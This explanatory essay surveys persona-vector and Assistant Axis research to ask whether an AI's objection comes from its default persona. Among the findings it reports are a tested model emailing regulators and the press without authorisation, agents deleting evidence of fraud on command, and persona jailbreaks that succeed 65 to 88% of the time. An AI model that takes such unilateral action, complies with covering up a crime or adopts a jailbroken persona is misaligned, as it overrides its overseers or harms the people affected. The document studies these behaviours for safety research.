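# Persona vectors as evidence on whether an AI objection comes from the default assistant persona

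## Who is speaking when a model objects

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train these models further to answer as a helpful assistant, but they can still write as a pirate, a strict auditor or the villain of a story. Researchers call each of these characters, with its traits and way of speaking, a *persona*. A *persona vector* is a direction in the numbers a model computes while it runs, along which one character trait, such as sycophancy, grows stronger or weaker. Related measurements estimate how close a model is to its usual assistant persona.

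An *objection* is a model's statement that it disagrees with a request or will not carry it out. A model that can speak as many characters can also object as many characters, and the text of the objection doesn't always show which one is speaking. Persona measurements may help identify the character. No published study seems to have applied them to objections specifically, so for now any answer has to rely on findings about related questions and some inference.

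### One refusal, four possible origins

Suppose an employee at a manufacturer asks the company's AI assistant to remove the adverse test results from a safety report. The assistant declines, saying that people who rely on the report would then think the product is safer than the tests showed.

Researchers have built test scenarios close to this one. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), the leaders of a fictional drug company overrule their Chief Medical Officer and release a drug despite an unconfirmed safety signal, and the AI agent can always object. Anthropic's 2025 system card (a report on a model's testing) for its model Claude Opus 4 describes a more dramatic case. The model was working in a simulated pharmaceutical company when it found a plan to hide 55 serious adverse events, and it emailed regulators and a news outlet before the user could step in. In *I must delete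 the evidence* (2026), a chief executive tells AI agents to delete messages that point to fraud and violence. Some agents declined or tried to get help, but others deleted the messages, in some cases after reasoning openly about the crime.

The manufacturer's assistant could have produced its refusal in four ways. In the first, the context contained no request for a particular character, so the model answered as its *default Assistant*, the persona a trained model shows when nobody requests another. The refusal then reflects how that persona tends to treat such requests.

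Or perhaps the employee had spent two hours talking to the model about guilt, and then about whether the model has a conscience. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found that emotional disclosures and pressing a model to reflect on its own workings reliably move it away from its default persona, even if nobody has told it to play a role. They call this *persona drift*.

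The manufacturer might also have used a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation) to assign the model a character, such as Marta, a safety inspector who never signs a doctored report. The model would then object because that is what Marta would do.

A prompt can also call for an objection without naming any character. The instructions might read "challenge any request that seems unethical", or the employee might ask a leading question. A developer can even type the first words of a refusal into the model's own turn. Anthropic's system card describes a harmful version of this technique, in which the model went on giving dangerous advice to stay consistent with words the user had written for it. The technique presumably works for refusals too.

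These origins can mix. The system prompt in the pharmaceutical case told Claude Opus 4 to "act boldly in service of your values", but did not tell it to email a regulator. Anthropic also saw similar, somewhat milder actions under subtler prompts. The prompt most likely amplified a tendency the model already had.

Deleting the results would mislead readers of the report whoever points that out, and the employee can check the claim against the tests. The speaker's identity matters for what the manufacturer can infer about the model from the refusal. If the default Assistant objected, other employees who make the same request will probably meet the same refusal, and the developer can treat it as a product of its training. If the conversation had drifted, a fresh one might go differently, and the drifted persona may be unreliable in other ways. An objection from Marta mainly shows that the model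 can play Marta. If the manufacturer's own prompt asked for challenges, the objection is not an independent second opinion.

This matters most to people who want to treat a model's objections as testimony about its values. Anthropic's system card includes an outside assessment by Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare. Eleos's interviewers found that simple differences in prompting could lead Claude to insist that it was a person or to describe itself as a pattern-matching system.

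Changing a model's persona can change how it evaluates a task as well as how it words its answer. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula that estimates, from a model's internal numbers, how much the model favours a task. They gave the open model Gemma-3-27B 500 pairs of ready-made answers, one carrying out a harmful task and the other a benign task on the same topic. With no persona prompt, the harmful task scored 4.52 points below the benign one. Under a prompt for an evil persona, it scored 1.15 points above. The researchers also fitted a formula to the output of a separate text-reading model that processed the same conversations, and this formula ranked the tasks in the same order with and without the evil persona. The words in the conversation alone therefore probably don't explain the change. An objection might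 likewise rest on an evaluation that another persona of the same model would reverse.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), gives the most explicit account of why one model can speak as many different personas, though they credit earlier writers with the underlying idea. Developers first *pre-train* a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. People wrote or appear in most of those documents, so good prediction requires a working model of people. In one of the paper's examples, a man must recommend a former colleague for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue that story well, a model must represent what each of the two knows and wants. Pre-training therefore teaches the model to simulate many personas. *Post-training*, the later phase in which developers reward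 good answers and discourage bad ones, then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

*The persona selection model* states its account formally in terms of probability. Pre-training gives the model a distribution over personas, including competing hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example then serves as evidence, so hypotheses that predicted the rewarded answer gain weight and the others lose it. Suppose the Assistant is equally likely to be a principled colleague, who would refuse to doctor a report 90% of the time, or an obedient clerk, who would refuse 30% of the time. After training rewards one refusal, the weight on the colleague rises from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. Developers do not run this calculation, but if the account is right, the ordinary adjustment of the model's parameters amounts to it.

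Post-training leaves a distribution over Assistant personas, and whatever the model reads while running narrows it further. Marks and colleagues use this to explain one kind of jailbreak, in which a prompt full of examples of the Assistant complying with everything is strong evidence that it will comply again. The four origins of the refusal fit this explanation too. A long emotional conversation, the instruction to be Marta and a request for challenges are all evidence about who speaks next. If so, the default Assistant differs from its alternatives by degree, and a numerical measurement suits that difference better than a yes-or-no test.

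Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant from the language model that enacts it. The model resembles an author, and the Assistant is a character in what it writes. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter page for general readers, compares discussing the Assistant's psychology to discussing Hamlet's, which makes sense even though Hamlet isn't real. "The Assistant objects to deleting the results" is therefore a claim about a character, and it doesn't imply that the network producing the text objects to anything. Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything beyond the persona has goals.

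Some evidence for this account comes from inside models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy from early versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B. Directions from the first 0.22% of pre-training could still push the post-trained model towards the trait, as one would expect if post-training selects among characters that already exist. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested the behaviour of models that had learned from stories with helpful and unhelpful characters. The default Assistant picked up the helpful character's habits more strongly. When a system prompt made the same models sarcastic, they picked up the sarcastic character's habits instead, though prompts for a saboteur and a peer had weaker effects.

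Marks and colleagues themselves raise a doubt about the internal evidence. Features that a model carries over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features it learns later. If so, researchers would find mostly features from pre-training, and the account would look better supported than it is.

### Activations, directions and steering

A model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a list of thousands of numbers and revises the list in a series of steps called *layers*. The list for one token at one layer is an *activation*. It is also a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Some *directions* in this space correspond to recognisable properties of the text or the speaker. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that a point's position along such a direction reflects how salient the property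 is at that stage. Researchers usually average the activations of a response's tokens to get one activation for the whole response.

A hypothetical model with only two numbers per activation is enough to show the arithmetic. Averaged over each response, its activations are (4, 1) and (6, 3) for two responses from the default Assistant, so their mean is (5, 2). For two responses in assigned roles, the averages are (1, 5) and (3, 7), so their mean is (2, 6). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives the *mean difference*, (3, −4), which points from role-play towards the default. Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by that length gives u = (0.6, −0.8), which has the same direction and a length of 1.

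The *projection* of an activation onto u is its position along that direction. Multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the products gives the projection, which for the default mean is 5 × 0.6 + 2 × (−0.8) = 1.4. *Cosine similarity* is the projection divided by the activation's length. It runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the activation and u.

| Response | Activation | Projection onto u | Cosine similarity with u |
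|---|---|---|---|
| Default mean | (5, 2) | 1.4 | 0.26 |
| Role-play mean | (2, 6) | −3.6 | −0.57 |
| Refusal A | (5, 3) | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| Refusal B | (9, 6) | 0.6 | 0.06 |

A projection of 0.6 has no meaning without reference points. Refusal A's 0.6 is much nearer to the default (1.4) than to role-play (−3.6). Refusal B has the same projection even though it lies far from A, because projecting onto one direction discards any differences in the thousands of dimensions at right angles to it.

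Researchers also use cosine similarity to compare two directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a similarity of only about 0.3 between their earliest trait directions and the final pre-trained ones, yet the early directions still worked. Directions about 70 degrees apart can evidently overlap enough to produce the same trait.

A projection only shows that a direction and a behaviour occur together. To test whether the direction causes anything, researchers use *steering*, which means changing the activations along that direction while the model runs and observing the output. Moskvoretskii and colleagues replace an activation h with h + c × μ × u, where μ is the average length of activations at that layer and c sets the strength. In the toy model, with μ = 6 and c = 0.5, this adds a vector of length 3, which moves the role-play mean from (2, 6) to (3.8, 3.6) and its projection from −3.6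 to −0.6.

Much weaker steering can be enough in a real model. Gilg and colleagues offered Gemma-3-27B a choice of two tasks and steered along their preference direction, adding it at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's. As the steering coefficient c rose from −0.06 to +0.06, the model's chance of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Steering worked best at layer 23 and prediction at layer 32, so the layer that best predicts a property isn't necessarily the best one for changing it.

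### What "default" means

The toy example assumed that someone had already collected default responses. Lu and colleagues collected them by asking each model the same 240 questions five times, once with no system prompt and four times with bland ones such as "Respond as yourself". Gilg and colleagues used no persona prompt. Both define the default operationally, as what the model does when nobody gives it a role.

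Deployed systems rarely meet that condition exactly. The manufacturer's system prompt probably says something like "you are a documentation assistant", which is a kind of role. Lu and colleagues labeled responses "somewhat role-playing" when the model still identified as an AI but showed some attributes of the role. This was the typical result for roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer. A documentation assistant's refusal may therefore come from a persona that differs slightly from the laboratory default but is still the Assistant.

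The definition also doesn't make the default persona the model's true self, since developers put a good deal of work into shaping it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character the company wants and plays a part in training. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its line that Claude should act as a "transparent conscientious objector" when it declines a task. The refusal over the safety report, including its reasons, closely matches that design. If the assistant is a Claude model, this makes it more plausible that the refusal came from the default persona, and it also means that the default is in part a company's specification.

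Attempts to find an agent underneath the personas have not produced much so far. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences common to all the personas they tested, which a single underlying agent might have produced, and found no clear sign of them. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) studied how models recognise their own output and concluded that they are recognising the Assistant, insofar as they have a self at all. Beckmann and Butlin ask which entity a mind would belong to, if there is one. Their strongest candidates are the model running in a single conversation, a persona within one conversation, and a persona across many, and they do not think the evidence yet decides between them.

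## Extracting a direction for a character trait

The toy direction u separated role-play from the default. The same subtraction can isolate a single trait if researchers can get a model to write some answers that show the trait and some that don't. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced an automated way to do this in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and later studies have mostly followed it with small changes.

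### From a description to a vector

The procedure starts with a description of the trait in ordinary language. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for example, describe a sycophantic character as one who tells people what they want to hear, true or not. A language model then expands the description into questions that could elicit the trait, a scoring guide, and pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair to show the trait and one to show its opposite.

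Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, extracted directions for 16 traits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. For each trait, they used five pairs of opposing system prompts and 40 questions. In one empathy pair, the first prompt was an instruction to show compassion and listen closely, and the second was to stick to the facts and treat the person's feelings as irrelevant. One question was how to support a friend who had just lost a job. The model answered every question under all ten prompts, producing 400 responses per trait.

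The model answers the same questions under the warm and cold prompts, so the subtraction removes most of what the answers share, such as the topic of job loss. An opposite prompt also separates the two groups more widely than no prompt would. But the vector then runs from coldness to empathy, and a model without instructions may fall anywhere along it.

Models don't always follow the prompt, so a judge model (here GPT-4.1-mini) scores how strongly each response shows the trait, from 0 to 100. Karny and colleagues kept responses to the trait prompts if they scored above 50, and responses to the opposite prompts if they scored below 50. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also discarded incoherent text, which mattered because their earliest models could barely write.

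For each remaining response, the researchers average the activations over its tokens, since empathy is a property of the whole answer and no single token is the obvious place to measure it. They then take the mean difference between the two groups:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h̄⁺ is the mean activation of the responses that show the trait, h̄⁻ is the mean for the opposite group, and v is the persona vector. Each layer of the model has its own v.

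The system prompt stays in the model's context while it writes, so the vector may partly reflect being told to behave in a certain way, as well as the behaviour itself. That would complicate the study of objections, because an instruction to object is one explanation the measurement should help rule out.

### Choosing a layer and testing the result

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension. They used half of the 40 questions to extract the vectors and the other half to test them. A vector that had only picked up the content of the extraction questions should do poorly on the test questions.

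To choose a layer, they steered the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at five different layers and had a judge score the answers. The average trait score was 71.4 at layer 20 and no higher than 56.9 at the other four. "Careless", for example, scored 84.4 at layer 20 but only 17.5 at layer 25. The best layer varies by model. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits and found that steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Researchers therefore have to repeat the search for each model, and they may need a separate search for the best layer to take readings from.

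Feng and colleagues then varied the strength of the steering. These are the judge's scores for four of the ten traits:

| Trait | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength +1 | Strength +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Adding more of the "outgoing" vector produces more of the trait. The "dependable" score has almost no room to rise because the unsteered model is already near the top of the scale. The "self-interested" score hardly changes even at double strength, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. The scores look sound. Judges from three companies gave similar numbers, and on a sample of 200 responses the main judge's ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of three human experts.

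The vectors for opposed traits, such as outgoing and solitary, also had strongly negative cosine similarities, so they point in roughly opposite directions. The vectors for some unrelated traits, such as nervous and careless, had positive similarities, perhaps because the traits often occur together in the text that models learn from. A rise along one of these vectors could therefore partly reflect the other trait.

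### Traits that bear on an objection

The most useful traits to measure in the refusal to doctor the safety report seem to be sycophantic, dramatic, subversive and conscientious. No published study seems to have measured them during objections, so we can only infer what a rise in each would suggest.

Sycophancy seems like the opposite of objecting, so an assistant that resists the employee should usually score low on it. A high score would suggest that the model objected because the employee seemed to want an objection, perhaps after a leading question.

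A rise in a dramatic trait would suggest that the model had started to write a scene with a brave whistleblower and a wicked company, but it could also reflect just emphatic wording. Zeng and colleagues' inventory has no "dramatic" trait, but it has a similar one, "hyperbolic", which was among the easiest to amplify in both of their models.

A subversive persona would oppose the people who run it and treat the safety report as another chance to defy them, unlike an assistant that declines this task but does the next one willingly. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues extracted a vector for subversiveness, so anyone who wanted to measure it would have to build and test one.

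Conscientiousness is the most natural explanation of the refusal, but a high reading for it would do little to show whether the default Assistant or Marta is speaking. It would fit the Assistant, since Feng and colleagues' unsteered model already scored 93.5 for "dependable", and it would fit Marta equally well, since the manufacturer invented her to be conscientious. A low reading would be more informative, because a careless persona that still refuses to alter a report probably has some other reason.

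Readings like these need a neutral reference point as well as the two extremes. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) adds neutral prompts to the positive and negative ones and estimates a trait score from 0 to 100 by interpolation. Suppose responses to conscientious prompts average 10 along the direction, responses to careless prompts 0, and responses to neutral prompts 8. An objection at 8 would look strongly conscientious compared only with the two extremes, but it would be ordinary for that model.

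### What a vector depends on

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested how much their vectors depended on the judge model and on the way they elicited the trait. When they replaced GPT-4.1-mini with a judge from another company, the vectors changed little, with cosine similarities of at least 0.93 between old and new for all four traits. The elicitation method mattered far more. They elicited "evil" in three ways, using a description of a character called Alex, dialogues in which Alex speaks, and short stories. The cosine similarities between the three resulting vectors were below 0.5.

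All three vectors could still make the model's answers more evil, but they produced somewhat different kinds of evil. Steering with the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of a moral cause and very little sadism. The description vector produced more attacks by characters whose pride had been hurt. There may be no single "evil" direction, and the same could be true of sycophancy. In the text used to extract the sycophancy vectors, characters rarely validated other people's emotions. A vector from that text might miss an objection that flatters the employee's feelings while turning down the request. It would be sensible to extract a vector for each trait in two or three ways and check whether their readings of an objection agree.

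Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that usable trait directions exist very early in pre-training, although some traits emerge later than others. The vector for evil was close to full strength after about 12 billion tokens of text, whereas the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. Later training changed how strongly the vectors worked, but the evil and sycophancy vectors lost much of their effect only when the model learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. Because the directions formed before the Assistant did, a sycophancy vector measures something that the Assistant shares with many characters in the training text. It can show that the speaker is being sycophantic, but not which character is speaking. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also caution that such a vector is "a representation-level summary rather than a complete account of the underlying mechanism".

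A vector can also be faulty in ways that routine tests don't reveal. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a steering vector for each of 710 people on that person's own speech, to make a model talk like them. This method differs from subtracting one set of answers from another, but their mistakes are instructive. Only 0.4% of the vectors' energy, a measure of their size, was specific to the person, and the rest was common to everyone. Neither the training error nor the usual checks of the output showed this.

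Retraining fixed that problem, but two others remained. Turning up a personality trait slightly lowered the model's score for that trait on a questionnaire, and a person's own vector predicted their speech no better than no vector. Researchers can easily check a sycophancy vector for both problems. They can steer in both directions to see whether the score moves the right way, and they can compare the vector's effect with that of no vector and of a vector for another trait.

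### Several traits at once

A persona that objects has many traits, so it matters whether the directions still work when combined. Feng and colleagues held their "outgoing" vector at a fixed strength and varied "compassionate" from −1 to +2. The agreeableness score rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while the extraversion score rose only from 84.2 to 86.1, so these two directions, at least, were nearly independent.

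Zeng and colleagues got more mixed results when they steered Qwen3-8B toward every pair of 19 general traits (171 pairs), with both vectors at the highest strength. In 64 pairs, both traits stayed strong. In 67, one stayed strong while the other scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone. In the remaining 40, both traits dropped by more than 20 points.

All 40 of these collapses involved two traits that the model shows little by default but can be steered to show. No pair collapsed if the model already showed at least one of the traits strongly. Zeng and colleagues suggest that default traits act as an anchor. They did not test random vectors of the same size, so some of the collapses may have happened simply because steering with two large vectors disrupted the model.

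Measuring a trait doesn't change the activations, so these failures don't directly apply to it. They are still a reason not to treat a persona as a simple sum of traits. An objection that scores high on both "dramatic" and "conscientious" may come from a character whose behaviour neither vector alone would predict.

### Features without a trait in mind

A persona vector can only measure a trait that someone thought to describe. *Sparse autoencoders* can avoid this limit. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, called *features*, using only a few at a time. Researchers look at the texts in which a feature is most active and then name it.

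Some of the features correspond to character traits. Marks and colleagues cite 2024 work that found features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. These features were strongly active on pre-training text where people displayed those traits, and adding them to a model's activations made the Assistant display the traits too.

The best-known example is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. The researchers compared a model's features before and after such training and identified one that they called the "toxic persona" feature, without needing to write toxic and non-toxic prompts.

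A similar comparison might work for objections. Someone could collect refusals from the default Assistant and from Marta, and look for the features that differ most, including ones nobody would have thought to name. But this would take much more computing than subtracting two averages, and the names people give to features are interpretations that may be wrong. A persona vector is more practical for testing a trait chosen in advance.

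### Where the refusals go

One weakness of the extraction procedure for studying objections is that it discards most refusals. Moskvoretskii and colleagues told their judge to return the word REFUSAL instead of a score whenever the model clearly declined to continue, so those responses couldn't pass the threshold and were left out of the average. In an extreme case, gpt-oss-20b refused to produce any positive examples when Zeng and colleagues put the word "evil" in its system prompt, so the formula for v had no first term.

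Discarding refusals keeps them from distorting the trait vector. Suppose a model has two numbers per activation, where the first rises with flattery and the second with refusing. Flattering answers average (6, 1), plain answers (2, 1) and refusals (2, 9). Without refusals, the sycophancy vector is (6, 1) − (2, 1) = (4, 0), which measures flattery alone. If a quarter of the responses to the sycophantic prompts were refusals and nobody removed them, the first mean would become (5, 3) and the vector (3, 2). Projected onto this direction, a refusal scores about 6.7 and a flattering answer about 5.5, so the "sycophancy" vector would respond more strongly to refusals than to flattery.

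Filtering solves that problem but leaves almost no refusals in the extraction data. In the toy model, the filtered vector is insensitive to refusal because of the numbers chosen. Nothing guarantees this in a real model, and researchers can't check it with data that contain so few refusals.

The filtering can also remove more refusals from one group than from the other. With a purely numerical score like the one Karny and colleagues describe, a refusal to be toxic would presumably get a low toxicity score and drop out of the toxic group, but a refusal in the opposite group could stay. The resulting vector would point slightly away from refusals, so any objection would look a little less toxic just because it is an objection.

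Trait directions seem to have some connection with refusal. Feng and colleagues tested their steered model on harmful requests designed to get past its safeguards. The requests succeeded 25.3% of the time without steering, 21.1% with steering towards "nervous" and 29.8% with steering towards "inventive". The differences are small, but neither trait has an obvious link to refusal.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues cite evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so it may be possible to measure a speaker's character apart from the act of refusing. One could try asking for refusals on both sides of the contrast. Half of the responses would decline to change the safety report while flattering the employee, and half would decline plainly. The subtraction would then largely remove refusal, just as it removes the topic.

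## Building and testing the Assistant Axis

A trait vector can't identify which character is speaking, so a direction for the default Assistant as a whole would help. Lu and colleagues built one, which they call the *Assistant Axis*, by recording hundreds of other characters and measuring how the default differs from them.

### Recording 275 characters

Lu and colleagues used three open models: Gemma 2 27B from Google, Qwen 3 32B from Alibaba and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. With help from a Claude model, they listed 275 roles, some human (such as gamer) and some not (such as hive). Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, for a total of 1,200 responses per role. The questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, were meant to bring out differences in character. The default Assistant also gave 1,200 responses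 to the same set of questions.

A judge model then labelled each response *fully role-playing* if it took on the role completely and didn't mention being an AI, *somewhat role-playing* if it kept the AI identity, or *no role-playing* if it refused or ignored the role.

The researchers dropped the responses with no role-playing. They grouped the rest by role and label, then averaged the activations in each group, usually at the model's middle layer, to get a *role vector*. A role can have two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". After removing roles with fewer than ten usable responses, they had between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

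These recordings probably contain few objections. Refusals were excluded, as they were for the trait vectors, and questions about taking credit for other people's work don't request anything the model would refuse. The axis therefore comes from characters giving their opinions, so applying it to a refusal is an extrapolation.

### Where the default Assistant sits

To see how the characters differ, Lu and colleagues used *principal component analysis*. This method finds the direction, or *component*, along which a set of points spreads out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. Although the role vectors have thousands of dimensions, just 4 components accounted for 70% of the variation between them in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

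But each role vector is an average over many answers, which cancels out most of the variation in topic and wording. In 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, the persona components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects the responses' topics and sentence structure.

The first component had nearly the same meaning in all three models. Fantastical characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan were at one end, and the consultant, the reviewer and the evaluator were at the other. The roles' positions on this component correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Later components differed more between models. The second ran from collective characters (swarm, hive) to individual ones (teenager, procrastinator) in Qwen and Llama, but in Gemma it looked more like a scale from informal to systematic.

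The researchers then located the default Assistant on this map. They rescaled each component so that the two most extreme roles were at 0 and 1. On the first component, the default Assistant was only 0.03 from the consultant's end. On each of the next nine, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end, so it was fairly ordinary on those components.

This evidence is stronger because the default played no part in calculating the components, which came only from how the roles differ from one another. The main difference turned out to be roughly how much each role resembles the Assistant. A second map, made from 240 traits instead of roles, was similar. Its first component had conscientious, methodical and calm at one end, and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other.

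The default persona differs somewhat between models. The traits most similar to it included "calm" and "methodical" in Gemma, "educational" and "meticulous" in Qwen, and "patient" and "diplomatic" in Llama. To study an objection, researchers therefore have to build the axis for the model that made it.

### The axis and the first component

One could simply use the first component as a measure of closeness to the Assistant. Lu and colleagues prefer a mean difference, which they calculate separately at every layer:

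a = d̄ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Here d̄ is the default Assistant's mean activation, r₁ to rₙ are the n fully role-playing vectors, and a is the Assistant Axis. The earlier toy example used the same subtraction to get (3, −4). The average excludes the "somewhat" vectors, so the axis points towards the default Assistant and away from characters that have dropped the AI identity.

In the three main models, the axis and the first component had a cosine similarity above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees there. Two random directions in a space with so many dimensions would almost always be close to 90 degrees apart, so the axis and the component have a lot in common but aren't interchangeable.

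The mean difference is preferable because the first component depends only on how the roles differ from one another. Suppose a toy model has four roles at (0, 0), (10, 0), (5, 1) and (5, −1), and its default Assistant is at (5, 4). The roles vary mostly from left to right, so the first component is horizontal, and the default falls halfway along it. The mean of the roles is (5, 0), so the mean difference is (0, 4), which is vertical, the only direction in which the default differs from the mean role.

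Something like this happened in Llama 3.1 70B, an older model related to one of the main models. Its first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from others, and the default persona was not at either end.

But the subtraction would produce a direction even in a model whose Assistant was no more distinctive than any other persona, and that direction includes every average difference between the two sets of responses. Part of the axis may reflect the instruction to play a role, as with the trait vectors, and part may reflect style. In Qwen, traits such as "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" pointed away from the Assistant, while "transparent" and "grounded" pointed towards it. If the default Assistant used very emphatic language to refuse to doctor the safety report, the refusal might look slightly like role-play on the axis.

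The axis also can't show which other character the model has adopted. Lu and colleagues found that the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant.

### What steering along the axis changes

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues steered all three models by adding a multiple of the axis to the activations at a middle layer for every token.

One experiment measured how easily a model loses its identity as an AI. It used 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as researcher and debugger, which unsteered models usually play while still identifying as an AI. The researchers combined four system prompts per role with five questions, including "Who are you?" and "Are you role-playing?", and a judge model classified each response by who seemed to be answering.

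Steering away from the Assistant made all three models claim other identities more often. When Qwen was acting as a debugger and had to give its name, it normally gave its own name and its developer's. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. With stronger steering, it became "C-17", a coder who prays to the god of the code.

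The replacement identity depended on the model. Qwen tended to adopt a human identity and Gemma a nonhuman one, while Llama adopted each about equally often. Very strong steering produced mystical, theatrical prose. The far end of the axis evidently doesn't correspond to a single character. Still, the experiment shows that the axis influences who the model claims to be, which is close to the question of whether an objection comes from the default persona.

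The other experiment used persona-based jailbreaks, which assign the model a character who would willingly help with something harmful. Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 combinations of a character and a question, covering 44 kinds of harm. The jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. When the models received the questions alone, they gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

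Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers, and steering away from it raised the rate slightly. In a later paper, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) tested a different persona jailbreak on Qwen 3 32B in nine languages. The model gave clear and useful help with harmful requests 51.1% of the time without steering, 22.9% when steered towards the Assistant and 57.7% when steered away from it.

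Some of this improvement may come from vaguer answers. A few of the harmless responses that Lu and colleagues print are generic business advice that hardly addresses the question, and Qwen sometimes produced nonsense when they steered it strongly. The judge seems fairly reliable, since it agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 sampled responses.

The steered models usually avoided harm by engaging with the question but giving a harmless answer. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. This is the most useful result for objections, because if the axis were mainly a direction for refusing, every objection would score close to the Assistant whichever persona was speaking, and the score couldn't help identify the persona. The steering results make it unlikely that the axis mainly measures refusal, though the small rise in refusals suggests that the two may overlap a little.

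### The axis before post-training

Lu and colleagues took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding *base models*, which have been through pre-training only.

Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers gave them the beginning of a sentence to continue, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 continuations for each opening at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant made the speakers more likely to be therapists or consultants and less likely to mention a religious purpose. They also described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful more often. Other changes differed between the models. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's mentioned creativity and curiosity less.

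The axis therefore had a meaning before the Assistant existed. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mostly inherits this meaning from helpful, harmless human characters in the training text, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI. This fits the persona selection model.

The researchers also repeated the mapping in base Gemma, calculating role vectors from its activations as it processed responses that post-trained Gemma had written. The first components of the two models had a cosine similarity of 0.93, and their vectors for each role had a similarity above 0.99. These figures are less impressive than they look, because both models were processing identical text. They show that the base model represents the responses in almost the same way, but not that it would have written the same responses itself.

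### Evidence from self-recognition

If the Assistant has a special place inside the model, it should also show up in tasks unrelated to the axis. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* provides some evidence of this from Llama 3.1 70B, the model whose first component did not pick out the Assistant.

The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, ranging from a librarian to a dragon. Then, as the default Assistant or one of the same personas, it judged whether it had written each summary. In a smaller test with ten personas, the Assistant gave an average probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries but only 0.05 to having written the pirate's. Across the 22 personas, the further a persona's activations were from the Assistant's, the less often the Assistant claimed to have written that persona's summaries (a correlation of −0.88).

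Predictability seemed to matter too. Let H(e, g) be the average *entropy* of the model's predictions when it reads persona g's text as persona e. Entropy is high when the model spreads its bets over many possible next tokens, and low when it is confident. For the Assistant's own judgements, a good predictor was

H(Assistant, g) − H(g, g)

The Assistant tended to reject texts that were much less predictable to it than to the personas that wrote them. The correlation was −0.81.

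If the Assistant were just one persona among many, the same rule should work when a pirate judges a dragon's summary. One would compare the pirate's entropy with the dragon's. For the most distinctive personas, this comparison predicted nothing. A different one worked much better:

H(Assistant, g) − H(e, g)

The pirate persona tends to claim to have written a text if the text is more predictable to the pirate than to the Assistant, whoever wrote it. The Assistant therefore serves as a baseline even when it is neither the writer nor the judge. To test whether another persona could serve as the baseline, the researcher tried each of the other 22. The Assistant was among the three best baselines for seven of the eight most distinctive judges, but it ranked 15th or lower out of 23 for judges that resembled it, such as the professor.

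The paper suggests that the model weighs two hypotheses, that its current persona wrote the text or that the Assistant did, because the Assistant is the only alternative it can always represent. It does not test this mechanism. The evidence about personas is correlational and comes from one model, and a rule built from it made only moderately good predictions for judges it had not seen (a correlation of 0.47). The distances come from layer 5, very early in the model, and cover every dimension, whereas an axis reading uses one direction at a middle layer. The study therefore supports the idea that the Assistant is a reference point for other personas, but it doesn't test the axis as a measurement.

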